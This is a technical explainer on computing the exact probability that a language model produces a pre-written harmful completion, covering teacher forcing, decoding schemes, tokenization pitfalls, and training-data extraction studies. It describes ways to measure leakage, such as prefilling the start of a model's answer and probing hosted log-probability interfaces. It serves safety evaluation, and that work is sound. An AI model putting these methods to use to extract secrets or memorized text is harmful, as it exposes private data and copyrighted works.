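# Computing the Exact Probability That a Language Model Produces a Specified Harmful Completion

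## What the probability of a given completion is

A large language model generates text by random draws, one small piece at a time, so the same question can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If the harmful answer is rare, a tester may run the model thousands of times without seeing it. But the model computes the probabilities for each draw, and anyone who can read them can write out a particular harmful answer in advance and calculate the chance that the model would produce it word for word, even if that chance is one in a billion. Some of the fullest accounts of this calculation come from research on memorization, which applies the same arithmetic to passages from the training data.

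### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are typically whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt is the input text, and the completion is the text the model produces after it; both are sequences of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive numbers that add up to one, and they are the probabilities of each token coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four possible words after "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities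 of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Software often changes the distribution before the draw, using a rule called the decoding scheme. With temperature, the program divides every score by a constant before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Top-k decoding discards all but the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so the choice is not random.

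### Multiplying along the string

A target string is a completion that someone writes down in advance in order to compute its probability. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a whole sequence is the chance of its first element, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For a prompt x and a target string y of n tokens, the string probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

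This formula is exact, but it was of limited use with older language models. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of the textbook, those models estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a corpus, and most long sequences never occur in any corpus, so the models had to cut the context down to the last word or two. A neural model computes a distribution for any context that fits its input, so it can compute every factor in the formula.

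In this example, the target string "Under the blue flower pot" is a harmless stand-in for a harmful answer, and each word is one token. The prompt contains a statement that the spare key is under the blue flower pot, an instruction to keep this secret, and then a question about where the key is. The probabilities here are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a model trained to decline. Most completions would open with some kind of apology, so the first token of the target is very unlikely, and the later ones are likely once the first is in place.

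| Target token | Conditional probability | Natural log | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under | 0.002 | −6.215 | 0.002 |
| the | 0.4 | −0.916 | 0.0008 |
| blue | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.00048 |
| flower | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.000432 |
| pot | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.000346 |
| Sum of logs | | −7.97 | |

The string probability is 0.000346, so the string would appear on average about once in 2,900 independent runs. A service that answered this prompt a million times a day would produce it roughly 346 times a day. The string is improbable mainly because its first token, "Under", is improbable. If a user could start the model's answer with that token, the other four would follow with probability 0.17, or about one time in six.

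The probability that the completion begins with these five tokens is 0.000346. The probability that it stops right after them is 0.000346 times the probability that the end token comes next.

A product like this shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has probability 0.9. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 100 tokens it is 0.0027%. A 200-token string with 0.5 at each step has a probability near 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is smaller than any positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so a program that multiplied the factors would return zero. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the factors, which gives the log of the product. For the 200-token string, the sum is −138.6. Exponentiating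 the sum gives the probability when it is needed, so exp(−7.97) is 0.000346 again. A difference of 2.3 in the natural log is a factor of ten in the probability.

### Teacher forcing

Generation needs one step of the network per new token, because each draw depends on the draws before it. A target string can be scored in one pass, because all its tokens are known at the start. The scorer feeds in the prompt followed by the whole target and reads off, at each position, the probability of the target's next token. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model always receives the correct history rather than its own previous guess. Even if the most probable token after "Under the" is something other than "blue", the calculation records the probability of "blue" and continues as if the model had drawn it.

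One pass is enough because a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, and a causal mask stops each position from using anything to its right. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) gives this as the reason a model can take in a complete sequence at once and still predict each token only from earlier ones. So the distribution at the position of "the" depends on the prompt, "Under" and "the", the same context it would have during generation, even though "blue flower pot" is in the same input. The output at the last prompt token gives the 0.002, the output at "Under" gives the 0.4, and so on down the table. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) credits the same property with making training highly parallel. It also makes scoring fast. Cooper and colleagues report that the single pass takes less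 time than the usual memorization test, which generates one completion greedily and compares it with the original.

### The computed value and the sampled estimate

The other way to learn how often a model produces a fixed string is to run the model many times and count. As the number of runs grows, the observed frequency approaches the computed probability. As confirmation, Cooper and colleagues cite extensive experiments by Jamie Hayes and colleagues, who proposed this measure of memorization.

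They differ in how much computation they take. In the spare-key example, 2,900 draws give one hit on average, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 8,700 draws, and estimating the probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes around 290,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures of about 300 samples to detect an event with probability 0.01, at a 5% risk of missing it, and about 100,000 to reliably estimate a probability of 0.001.

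Counting samples becomes impractical at lower probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as out of reach for plain sampling, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that the sampled estimate of a sufficiently rare event will almost certainly be zero. A teacher-forced pass takes the same amount of computation whether the string's probability is 10⁻⁹ or 0.5.

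### What the number is exact for

The computed value is exact for one model, one prompt, one decoding scheme and one token sequence. Retraining the model changes the token probabilities, and so does any edit to the prompt, including the hidden instructions a developer places before the user's words.

The decoding scheme can greatly change the probability of a completion, so a probability reported without it is incomplete. Suppose that the 0.002 for "Under" comes from the raw distribution, and that "Sorry" has a probability of 0.95 at the same position. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Under" drops to about 0.000004, some 450 times lower. If the software keeps only the top 40 tokens and "Under" is not among them, the probability of the whole string is exactly zero. It is also zero under greedy decoding, because "Sorry" is more likely than "Under".

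The computed probability is for one specific token sequence, which is easy to overlook because readers see only text. The same text can come from different tokens. For example, "flower" might be one token, or "flow" followed by "er". Software that converts text to tokens picks one standard split, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax gives every other split a probability above zero too. The probability of the text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, so no efficient general method is known, though its experiments suggest that the standard split usually accounts for most of the probability.

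*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ignoring the other splits causes an error of no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, and more for text with long, complex words. Because this is a percentage of a logarithm, the relative error in the probability can be much larger. If the 0.5% figure applied to the spare-key string, the error would be 0.5% of 7.97, or 0.04, and the probability would rise by about 4%. For the 200-token string from earlier, it would be 0.5% of 138.6, or 0.69, and the probability would double. A factor of two at 10⁻⁶¹ doesn't matter for most purposes, but the computed probability is exact only for the token sequence and approximate for the sentence a person reads.

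### One string, a list of strings, a meaning

"Under the blue flower pot" and "It's beneath the flower pot, the blue one" both reveal where the spare key is, so someone worried about the secret would care about either answer. This leaves three probabilities to distinguish: that the model produces one particular string, that it produces any string on a given list, and that it expresses the harmful meaning in any wording.

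The probability that a model produces any one of a list of different completions is the sum of their probabilities, because each run produces only one completion. No completion on the list may be the beginning of another, or the sum will count some runs twice. Completions that include their end tokens always meet this condition. Cooper and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta, with the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had probability 0.1431, and two continuations that differed from it by a few tokens had probabilities 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting one of the three was 0.3579.

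The question about meaning needs a definition first. The harmful class is the set of all completions that count as the same harmful content under a stated rule, and the total harmful probability is the sum of the string probabilities of everything in that set:

total harmful probability = Σ P(y | x), over every completion y in the harmful class

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a rare event this way, with a yes-or-no function on completions as the rule. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge, a second model that scores each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and counts a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. A judge that counts fewer completions as harmful gives a smaller total for the same model and prompt, so a total harmful probability means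 little unless its rule is stated.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) encountered these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they used three measures of how often Anthropic's Claude models would give instructions for dangerous substances. The first, the probability of one specific harmful sentence, takes a single forward pass, but they caution that it may not reflect the real likelihood of useful instructions. The second, the probability of a revealing keyword given the query and the words before it, takes equally little compute and is higher, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. (In the spare-key example this would be the 0.6 for "blue", which is only one factor of the product and so a poor guide to how often the secret gets out.) The third, the probability that a random answer contains useful instructions, is closest to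 what they wanted to know, but it takes much more compute because it requires repeated sampling.

No one can compute the total by scoring every candidate. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a harmful answer is usually much longer. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish with negligible probability, but knowing this does not identify the ones that matter. Sampling avoids the need to identify them, but the model must generate every sampled answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model. With one greedy answer per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer; with 10,000 sampled answers each, 74% got at least one. The judge counted harmful answers in any wording, so teacher forcing on a sentence written beforehand could not have produced the 74% figure.

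A list's share is the fraction of the total harmful probability that its strings account for. If the total in the spare-key example were 0.01, the single string, with probability 0.000346, would have a share of about 3.5%. In the *Gatsby* case, the class consists of near-copies of the passage, and three of them alone add up to 0.3579, so the share of the exact passage is at most 40%. Teacher forcing gives the numerator of this fraction exactly but leaves the denominator, the total, unknown. Because probabilities are never negative, however, the total is at least the sum over any list of distinct completions from the class.

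## How to score one target string

Scoring a target string takes about ten lines of code, and a mistake in any of them usually produces a plausible number instead of an error message. In this pseudocode, positions start at zero, and each row of logits holds one score for every token in the vocabulary.

```
prompt_ids = tokens of the filled-in chat template, up to and
             including the marker that opens the model's turn
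target_ids = tokens of the target string (plus end token, if wanted)
m, n       = number of prompt tokens, number of target tokens

logits = model(prompt_ids + target_ids)   # one forward pass
rows   = logits[m-1 .. m+n-2]             # the row before each target token
rows   = decoding_scheme(rows)            # omit for the raw score
logp   = log_softmax(rows)                # in 32-bit arithmetic
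score  = sum of logp[j, target_ids[j]] for j = 0 .. n-1
```

The string probability is exp(score). For the spare-key string the score is −7.97 and the probability is 0.000346.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, fed each string to the model one token at a time. Cooper and colleagues replaced that loop with the single pass. On four GPUs, they scored 10,000 sequences of 100 tokens in two and a half minutes, using a one-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models. The pass gives a log-probability at every position. Hayes and colleagues point out that a researcher can therefore change where the prompt ends and the target begins without rerunning the model.

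### Filling in the chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format called the chat template. Its special tokens mark where the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. The memorization studies don't use a template because they score only models that continue raw text. To score a harmful answer from a chat model, a researcher needs that model's template and the system prompt of the deployment being studied.

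If the prompt ends before the marker that opens the model's turn, that marker is the most likely next token, so the first token of every possible answer gets a very low probability. The model's stock refusal then scores about as low as the harmful string, which is a sign of this error. If the program encodes the markers as ordinary text, the tokenizer splits them into letters and punctuation, and the prompt has noticeably more tokens than it should. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same script can return a slightly different score the next day.

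The start-of-sequence token is easy to leave out by mistake, because some tokenizers add it automatically and others don't. The Pythia tokenizer doesn't, and the original code of Hayes and colleagues left the token out. Cooper and colleagues added it and reran the test on 10,000 passages of Enron e-mail. With the one-billion-parameter model, the share of passages with any chance of exact reproduction rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, while the share that greedy decoding reproduced fell from 0.76% to 0.74%. Differences this small are hard to recognize as signs of a bug. The input can also end up with two start tokens, if the template and the tokenizer each add one. Printing the first few tokens of the input reveals either mistake.

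### Where the prompt ends and the target begins

In GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones, the token for a word usually includes the space before it. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a space at the end of the prompt can change the next token's probability. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends with a space, producing the same text requires the token "one" without a space, which has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two million times lower.

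This bug is hard to spot in a harmful target because it produces one very improbable token followed by several probable ones, the same pattern as in the spare-key string. A researcher could easily mistake it for the effect of good safety training. One test is to score a harmless answer that the model nearly always gives. If the first token of that answer is also very improbable, the boundary is wrong. Another test is to encode the prompt and target together as one text and check that the first m tokens match those of the prompt alone. Chat templates normally end in a special token or a line break, so the target should start without a space.

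The boundary is harder to place when the supplied text ends inside a word, as it may when an attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A common fix, token healing, drops the last token of the prompt and has the model generate it again, requiring the new token to start with the dropped characters. This fails in an example from Vieira and colleagues, where GPT-2's tokenizer splits the end of "Hello, worl" into "wor" and "l". After the "l" is dropped, the model generates "l" again and continues with "worlwide".

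The exact solution is to add up the probabilities of all the shortest token sequences whose text starts with the given characters. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 of them, but the most likely one, which contains the whole token for "world", has 98.2% of the probability. A search that keeps only the most likely sequences therefore comes close to the full sum. Whether to make this correction depends on what the score is for. If a deployed service encodes the broken-off prompt in the standard way, its users get outputs from the distorted distribution, so the score for that service should use that distribution too.

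### The shift, the softmax and the sum

If a program doesn't shift the rows by one position, it looks up the probability that "Under" follows "Under", and makes the same mistake with every other token in the string. All five factors are then tiny, when only the first should be. Some library functions do the shift internally, and if the program shifts the rows again, it reads each token's probability from the row two places before it.

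If the program skips the log-softmax, it adds up raw logits, which have no fixed scale. A positive total reveals the error because it would mean a probability above one, but a negative total looks normal. To catch the error reliably, the program can check that the exponentials of each row of log-probabilities add up to one.

The sum should cover only the target's tokens. If it includes the prompt's tokens, the result is the probability of the prompt and target together, and lengthening the prompt lowers the score. Programs that score several strings at once pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these get into the sum or the context, a string's score depends on which other strings are in the batch.

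Many libraries return the average loss per token instead of the sum. For the spare-key string, the average is 1.594. A program that uses exp(−1.594) as the string's probability will report 0.203, which is too high by a factor of nearly 600.

### Begins with, equals, contains

The calculation includes the end token only if the output must be exactly the target string, rather than just begin with it. If the end token has a probability of 0.7 after "pot", the exact-match probability is 0.000346 × 0.7 = 0.000242. The remaining 0.000104 is the probability of longer answers that begin with the same five words.

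For a leaked secret, "begins with" is usually the better choice, because the listener learns the location whatever comes next. The end token matters when the user of the score cares about the complete answer, or plans to add the probabilities of several strings and one might be the beginning of another. Chat models often have two end tokens, one for the end of a turn and one for the end of a document. A near-zero end factor after an obviously finished answer suggests that the program is using the wrong one. Generation can also stop at a length limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of unwanted outputs, counts an answer that reaches the limit as complete, with no end factor.

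Here, "begins with" refers to tokens. An answer that opens "Under the blue flower pots" begins with the same characters as the target ending in "pot", but if "pots" is a single token, the target's score excludes that answer. The sum that Vieira and colleagues use for partial words would include it.

Neither score is the probability that the output contains the string, because the string can also appear after other text. For example, the model might say "Sure, it's under the blue flower pot", or apologize first and then reveal the secret. Computing this probability exactly would require summing over every text that could come before the string, which no single pass can do. The probability that the output contains the string is at least as large as the "begins with" probability, and it may be much larger for a model that often opens with a pleasantry.

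### Adjusting for the decoding scheme

The raw score describes sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off. For any other decoding scheme, the program has to change each row before looking up the target token. At temperature T, a token with raw probability p gets

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of q^(1/T) over the raw probabilities q of all tokens in the row)

The denominator differs from row to row, so the program can't just raise the string's total probability to the power 1/T. The table applies a temperature of 0.5 to the spare-key string. It keeps the 0.95 for "Sorry" at the first position, spreads the remaining probability thinly over the other tokens, and includes only one alternative to the target token at each later position.

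| Target token | Raw probability | At temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under | 0.002 | 0.0000044 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| blue | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| flower | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| pot | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0.000346 | 0.00000088 |

The lower temperature makes the string about 390 times less likely, almost entirely because of the first token. Squaring the raw product would have given 0.00000012, about a seventh of the correct value.

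For top-k sampling, Cooper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction, rescale each kept token's probability by subtracting the log of the kept tokens' total probability from the token's log-probability. If the top 40 tokens hold 0.98 of the probability, a kept token's probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.408.

As Hayes and colleagues explain, a larger k doesn't always mean a larger probability. A token ranked 30th has zero probability at k = 20, a positive probability at k = 40, and a slightly lower one at k = 80, because the total is then divided among more tokens.

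Long strings often have zero probability, because one token outside the cutoff rules out the whole string. Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 Enron passages with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that about 9,000 had zero probability at k = 40, even though the passages came from the model's training data. A researcher's own wording of a harmful answer probably scores zero at least as often, because nothing in the procedure steers it toward tokens the model ranks highly.

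Nucleus sampling can be stricter than top-k. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 0.9. In the spare-key example, "Sorry" reaches 0.95 by itself, so it is the only token kept and the target has probability zero. Applying a high temperature before the cutoff could bring "Sorry" below 0.9 and let other tokens in. With top-k, the order doesn't matter because temperature doesn't change the ranking.

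All of these adjustments work on stored logits, so a researcher can score many decoding schemes from one forward pass. The raw score is worth reporting too, because it measures how unlikely the string is even when a particular sampler can't produce it and the adjusted score is zero.

### Length normalisation

The length-normalised probability is the string probability raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. For the spare-key string it is 0.000346^(1/5), or 0.20. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The model gives the full string about once in 2,900 runs, not 20% of the time. At the same average of 0.20 per token, a 50-token string would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁵.

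The conversion can also mislead in the other direction. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to 87.1% per token. A two-token string with a probability of 10% at each step has a much lower per-token probability, but its total probability is 1%, ten times the extraction threshold.

Extending the spare-key string with 45 predictable tokens, each with probability 0.99, lowers the string probability from 0.000346 to 0.00022 but raises the length-normalised probability from 0.20 to 0.85. The string still contains the one improbable token that protects the secret, but the predictable tokens now dominate the average. Adding just the end token to the five-token example also lowers the string probability, to 0.000242, and raises the length-normalised probability, to 0.25.

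Length normalisation is useful for comparing how well a model predicts texts of different lengths. Perplexity, a standard measure of this, is the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability (4.9 in the example). The comparison fails between models with different vocabularies, because the same sentence has a different number of tokens in each. Chirkova and colleagues divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

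### Other tokenizations of the same text

Even a short text can have many splits besides the standard one that the program scores. Vieira and colleagues count 78 for "Hello, world" under GPT-2's vocabulary, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports 52 for "Tokens" under Meta's Llama 2 vocabulary. In both cases the standard split has nearly all the probability.

The exceptions are mostly rare words. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma model gives a probability of 0.47 to the standard split and 0.52 to the more natural "tongue" plus "less". The paper's most extreme case is the invented-looking word "Hypnopaturist", where the standard split has 0.0004 of the probability and another split has 0.9948. When a target contains an unusual chemical or medical name, it is therefore worth trying a few splits of that name.

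It is less clear how much this matters for longer text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* found no case in which its estimate of the full sum was meaningfully above the standard split's probability. For GPT-2, Chirkova and colleagues measured gaps of 0.3% of the log-likelihood on news, 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. For the 200-token string with probability 0.5 at each step, a 2% gap would be 2.8 natural-log units, or a factor of 16 in the probability. Vieira and colleagues also found a clear difference for four newer models on Wikipedia text.

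Nonstandard tokens are more likely in free generation, because a long output has many places for one to occur. Measurements in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* imply that Llama 3.1 8B produces an entirely standard token sequence only about 38% of the time when it writes without a prompt. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that most of the nonstandard outputs in its analysis were code or non-English text, so a short English answer is much less likely to contain a nonstandard token.

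To check whether a token sequence is standard, a researcher can decode it to text, encode the text again and compare the two sequences. This is worth doing when the target string comes from a sampled output. If the sequences differ, the researcher should score the original tokens, since the model didn't produce the re-encoded ones. To get closer to the probability of the text, the program can add up the probabilities of the most likely splits, which gives a lower bound, or sample splits and weight them. Chirkova and colleagues sampled 30 splits per text. Sampling takes longer because their method builds each split block by block.

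### Rounding and run-to-run variation

Most models run in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two common 16-bit formats differ in precision. Between 16 and 32, where a large logit might fall, float16 values are about 0.016 apart and bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If bfloat16 rounding added an independent error at each step of a 50-token string, the score would typically be off by about 0.25, or nearly 30% of the probability. Converting the logits to 32 bits before the log-softmax avoids adding further error, but it can't restore digits already lost to rounding.

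Cooper and colleagues ran their Enron test in both float16 and float32 and saw no significant difference. That result concerns rates over 10,000 passages, where individual errors largely cancel out, so a single string's score may still differ between the two formats. They ran the Llama 3 models in bfloat16 because Meta trained them in that format. Scores from a compressed (quantised) copy of a model apply only to that copy.

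The same string can also get slightly different scores on different runs. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and on graphics processors that order varies with the batch size and hardware. A shift in the third digit makes no practical difference unless a target token is close to the top-k cutoff. With k = 40, for example, a tiny change can move the token from 40th to 41st place, which changes the string's probability from positive to zero. Scoring the string several times with different batch sizes shows how large the variation is.

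### Which interfaces return the numbers

The procedure requires log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. As of late 2026, the dependable way to get them is to run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The standard libraries return the full logits. Server software such as vLLM can return log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, so a user can put the target at the end of the prompt and get its log-probabilities that way. A developer can do the same with its own closed model, and Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers use such calculations to decide whether to release a version.

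Access to log-probabilities is less consistent among hosted services and varies by model. OpenAI's early completions interface could return them for supplied text. Through 2025, its chat interface returned them only for tokens the model generated, with up to 20 alternatives per position, and Anthropic's public interface returned none. It is worth checking the current documentation for a specific hosted model before planning to score it.

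If a service lists only the 20 most likely tokens at each position but lets users write the start of the model's answer, a user can supply the target one token at a time and look for the next token in each list. When a token is missing, its probability is at most that of the last one listed, so the product is only an upper bound. Correcting for temperature requires the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, not just the target token's. Hosted services may also add instructions that the user can't see, in which case the score applies to a prompt that nobody outside the company fully knows.

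### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, often in a part of the output that users don't see. The answer's probability then depends on every reasoning text r that the model might produce:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r), over all reasoning texts r

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the target answer is an average of its probability after each possible reasoning text, weighted by how likely that text is. A single forward pass can't compute this average. If the program puts the target directly after the prompt, the score is close to zero for any answer, because the model almost always starts with reasoning. If the program inserts an empty reasoning section first, the score is the answer's probability when the model doesn't reason, which may be very different from the average.

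A researcher can sample several reasoning texts, append the target to each, score the target by teacher forcing, and average the resulting probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues do something similar for two reasoning models. For each sampled reasoning text, they compute bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer, although their purpose is to see whether answers follow from the reasoning before them.

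The average has to be over probabilities, not their logs. Suppose the spare-key answer has probability 10⁻⁸ after nine out of ten reasoning texts, and 0.1 after the tenth, in which the model decides to help. The average probability is 0.01. Averaging the ten log scores and exponentiating gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 200,000 times too low. The mean of the logs can never exceed the log of the mean, so averaging logs either makes the model look safer than it is or leaves the result unchanged.

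Even when the average is right, the result is only an estimate and can miss rare reasoning texts. If one text in a thousand leads to disclosure, a sample of ten has a 99% chance of containing none, and the estimate will usually be far too low. Scoring a fixed reasoning text together with the answer gives an exact probability, but only for that text followed by that answer.

### Checking the program

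A table of the target's tokens and their probabilities, like the one for the spare-key string, makes most boundary and shift errors easy to see, so it is the first thing to look at.

The chain rule provides another check. The score for "Under the" and the score for "blue flower pot" with "Under the" added to the end of the prompt should add up to −7.97. A further check is to score the model's greedy answer. Each of its tokens should have the highest probability in its row, except where rounding reverses a near-tie.

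The most thorough test is to compare a string's computed probability with how often it appears in samples, using a string common enough to appear many times. Suppose the program computes a probability of 0.30 for the exact answer "Sorry, I can't share that" followed by the end token. The answer should then appear about 300 times in 1,000 samples, and a count outside 271 to 329 would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. A count of 180 would suggest that scoring and sampling used different templates, system prompts or decoding schemes. Hayes and colleagues ran this test on 250 Wikipedia passages, drawing 1,000 samples for each from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the computed and observed values matched.

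The samples should come from the deployed service, or at least from separate code. If the sampler and the scorer both leave out the start token, their results will match but be wrong. Cooper and colleagues exactly reproduced the earlier Enron figures when they also left out the token.

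## Judging whether a score is high

Whether the spare-key string's probability of 0.000346 is high depends on what the number is used for. A service operator wants to know how often the string will appear, while someone studying the model wants to know whether it is more probable than other sentences of the same kind. Memorization researchers have developed methods for both questions, and most of these methods also work for harmful strings.

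### From planted secrets to a yes-or-no test

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues inserted a made-up sentence containing a secret random number into training data, trained a model on the data, and ranked the secret by probability against all the other numbers that could have filled the same slot. Their measure, exposure, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible secrets minus the base-2 logarithm of the true secret's rank. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the rank is also the number of guesses an attacker would need if they tried the most probable values first.

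Exposure requires a known set of alternatives, which ordinary training text doesn't have. For such text, researchers mostly used the greedy test mentioned earlier, which checks whether a model continues a training passage exactly.

The result is only a yes or a no, and it depends heavily on the decoding method. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on 1,000 passages that each occurred once in its training data. When the program kept only the best continuation at each step, it recovered 37.0% of the 50-token targets. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations, recovered 50.6% when it kept two and about 51% when it kept as many as seven.

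Hayes and colleagues show how a greedy test can miss a likely string. In one 50-token target, every token except the 37th was the most likely next token under a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The 37th was the second most likely, so greedy decoding produced a different token there and never returned to the passage. The test recorded a failure. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the same target had a probability of 16.2%, or about one run in six.

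The opposite error is also possible, because greedy decoding can produce a string that has a very low probability. If each of the string's 50 tokens is the model's top choice, with probability 0.6, greedy decoding produces the string every time, but sampling from the raw distribution produces it about once in 120 billion runs.

### How many draws a probability implies

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with the string probability, and called the method probabilistic extraction. If one draw produces the string with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore

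1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance c, the number of draws must be at least

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, the formula gives −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 draws. With 100 draws, the chance of seeing the string is about 10%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so a 95% chance of seeing the string takes about 3 ÷ p draws. The formula assumes that every draw uses the same prompt and decoding scheme and that no draw affects another, so it doesn't apply to a service that stores an answer and returns the same copy to later users.

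The number of draws can change a study's conclusion. On the Enron passages described earlier, greedy decoding with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of the targets. With unlimited draws, top-k sampling would reproduce every target with a probability above zero, which is 9.04% of them, but with few draws it would reproduce less than 1.3%. Matching the greedy figure takes more than 17 draws if a target counts as reproduced when it has a 50% chance of appearing, and more than 169 if it needs a 99.9% chance.

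The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can also change which model has the higher rate. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of draws.

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a particular n or c, because the acceptable risk depends on the content. A stock phrase is harmless even if it appears after a few draws, while a credit card number that takes many draws is still a problem because a thief can check each guess elsewhere. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more, for example by limiting the rate of queries.

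### A fixed threshold for 200 books

In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied their extraction threshold of 0.001 to every book. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random and the other half by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

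For each book, they moved a window forward ten characters at a time. At each position, the first 50 tokens were the prompt and the next 50 were the target. They used top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1. Their main measure, coverage, is the fraction of a book's characters that fall inside at least one target whose probability is above the threshold.

Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, 91% of the text lay in targets with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% in targets with a probability of at least 50%. Starting from the book's first few words, Cooper and colleagues could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, 0.38% of the text lay in targets with a probability of at least 1%.

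The results also varied by model. At the same level, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25% for Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. An average would have hidden these differences, because Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

To check that the 0.001 threshold didn't count lucky guesses, the same procedure was run on models that could not have memorized the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not seen whole copyrighted books in training, passed the threshold on one of the books only in four short stretches, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible. On books published in 2025, the Llama models passed it only for copyright notices and popular quotes. In one of those books, a novel with about 62,000 windows, no other target reached 10⁻¹⁵. The threshold therefore excluded lucky guesses, but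 it was also more than a trillion times higher than any probability given to the novel's own unseen prose.

### Matched text as the baseline

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed threshold with one calculated from text the model wasn't trained on. The model can't have memorized this text, so the probabilities it assigns to it show how high predictability alone can push a score. A training passage counts as evidence of memorization only if it scores higher.

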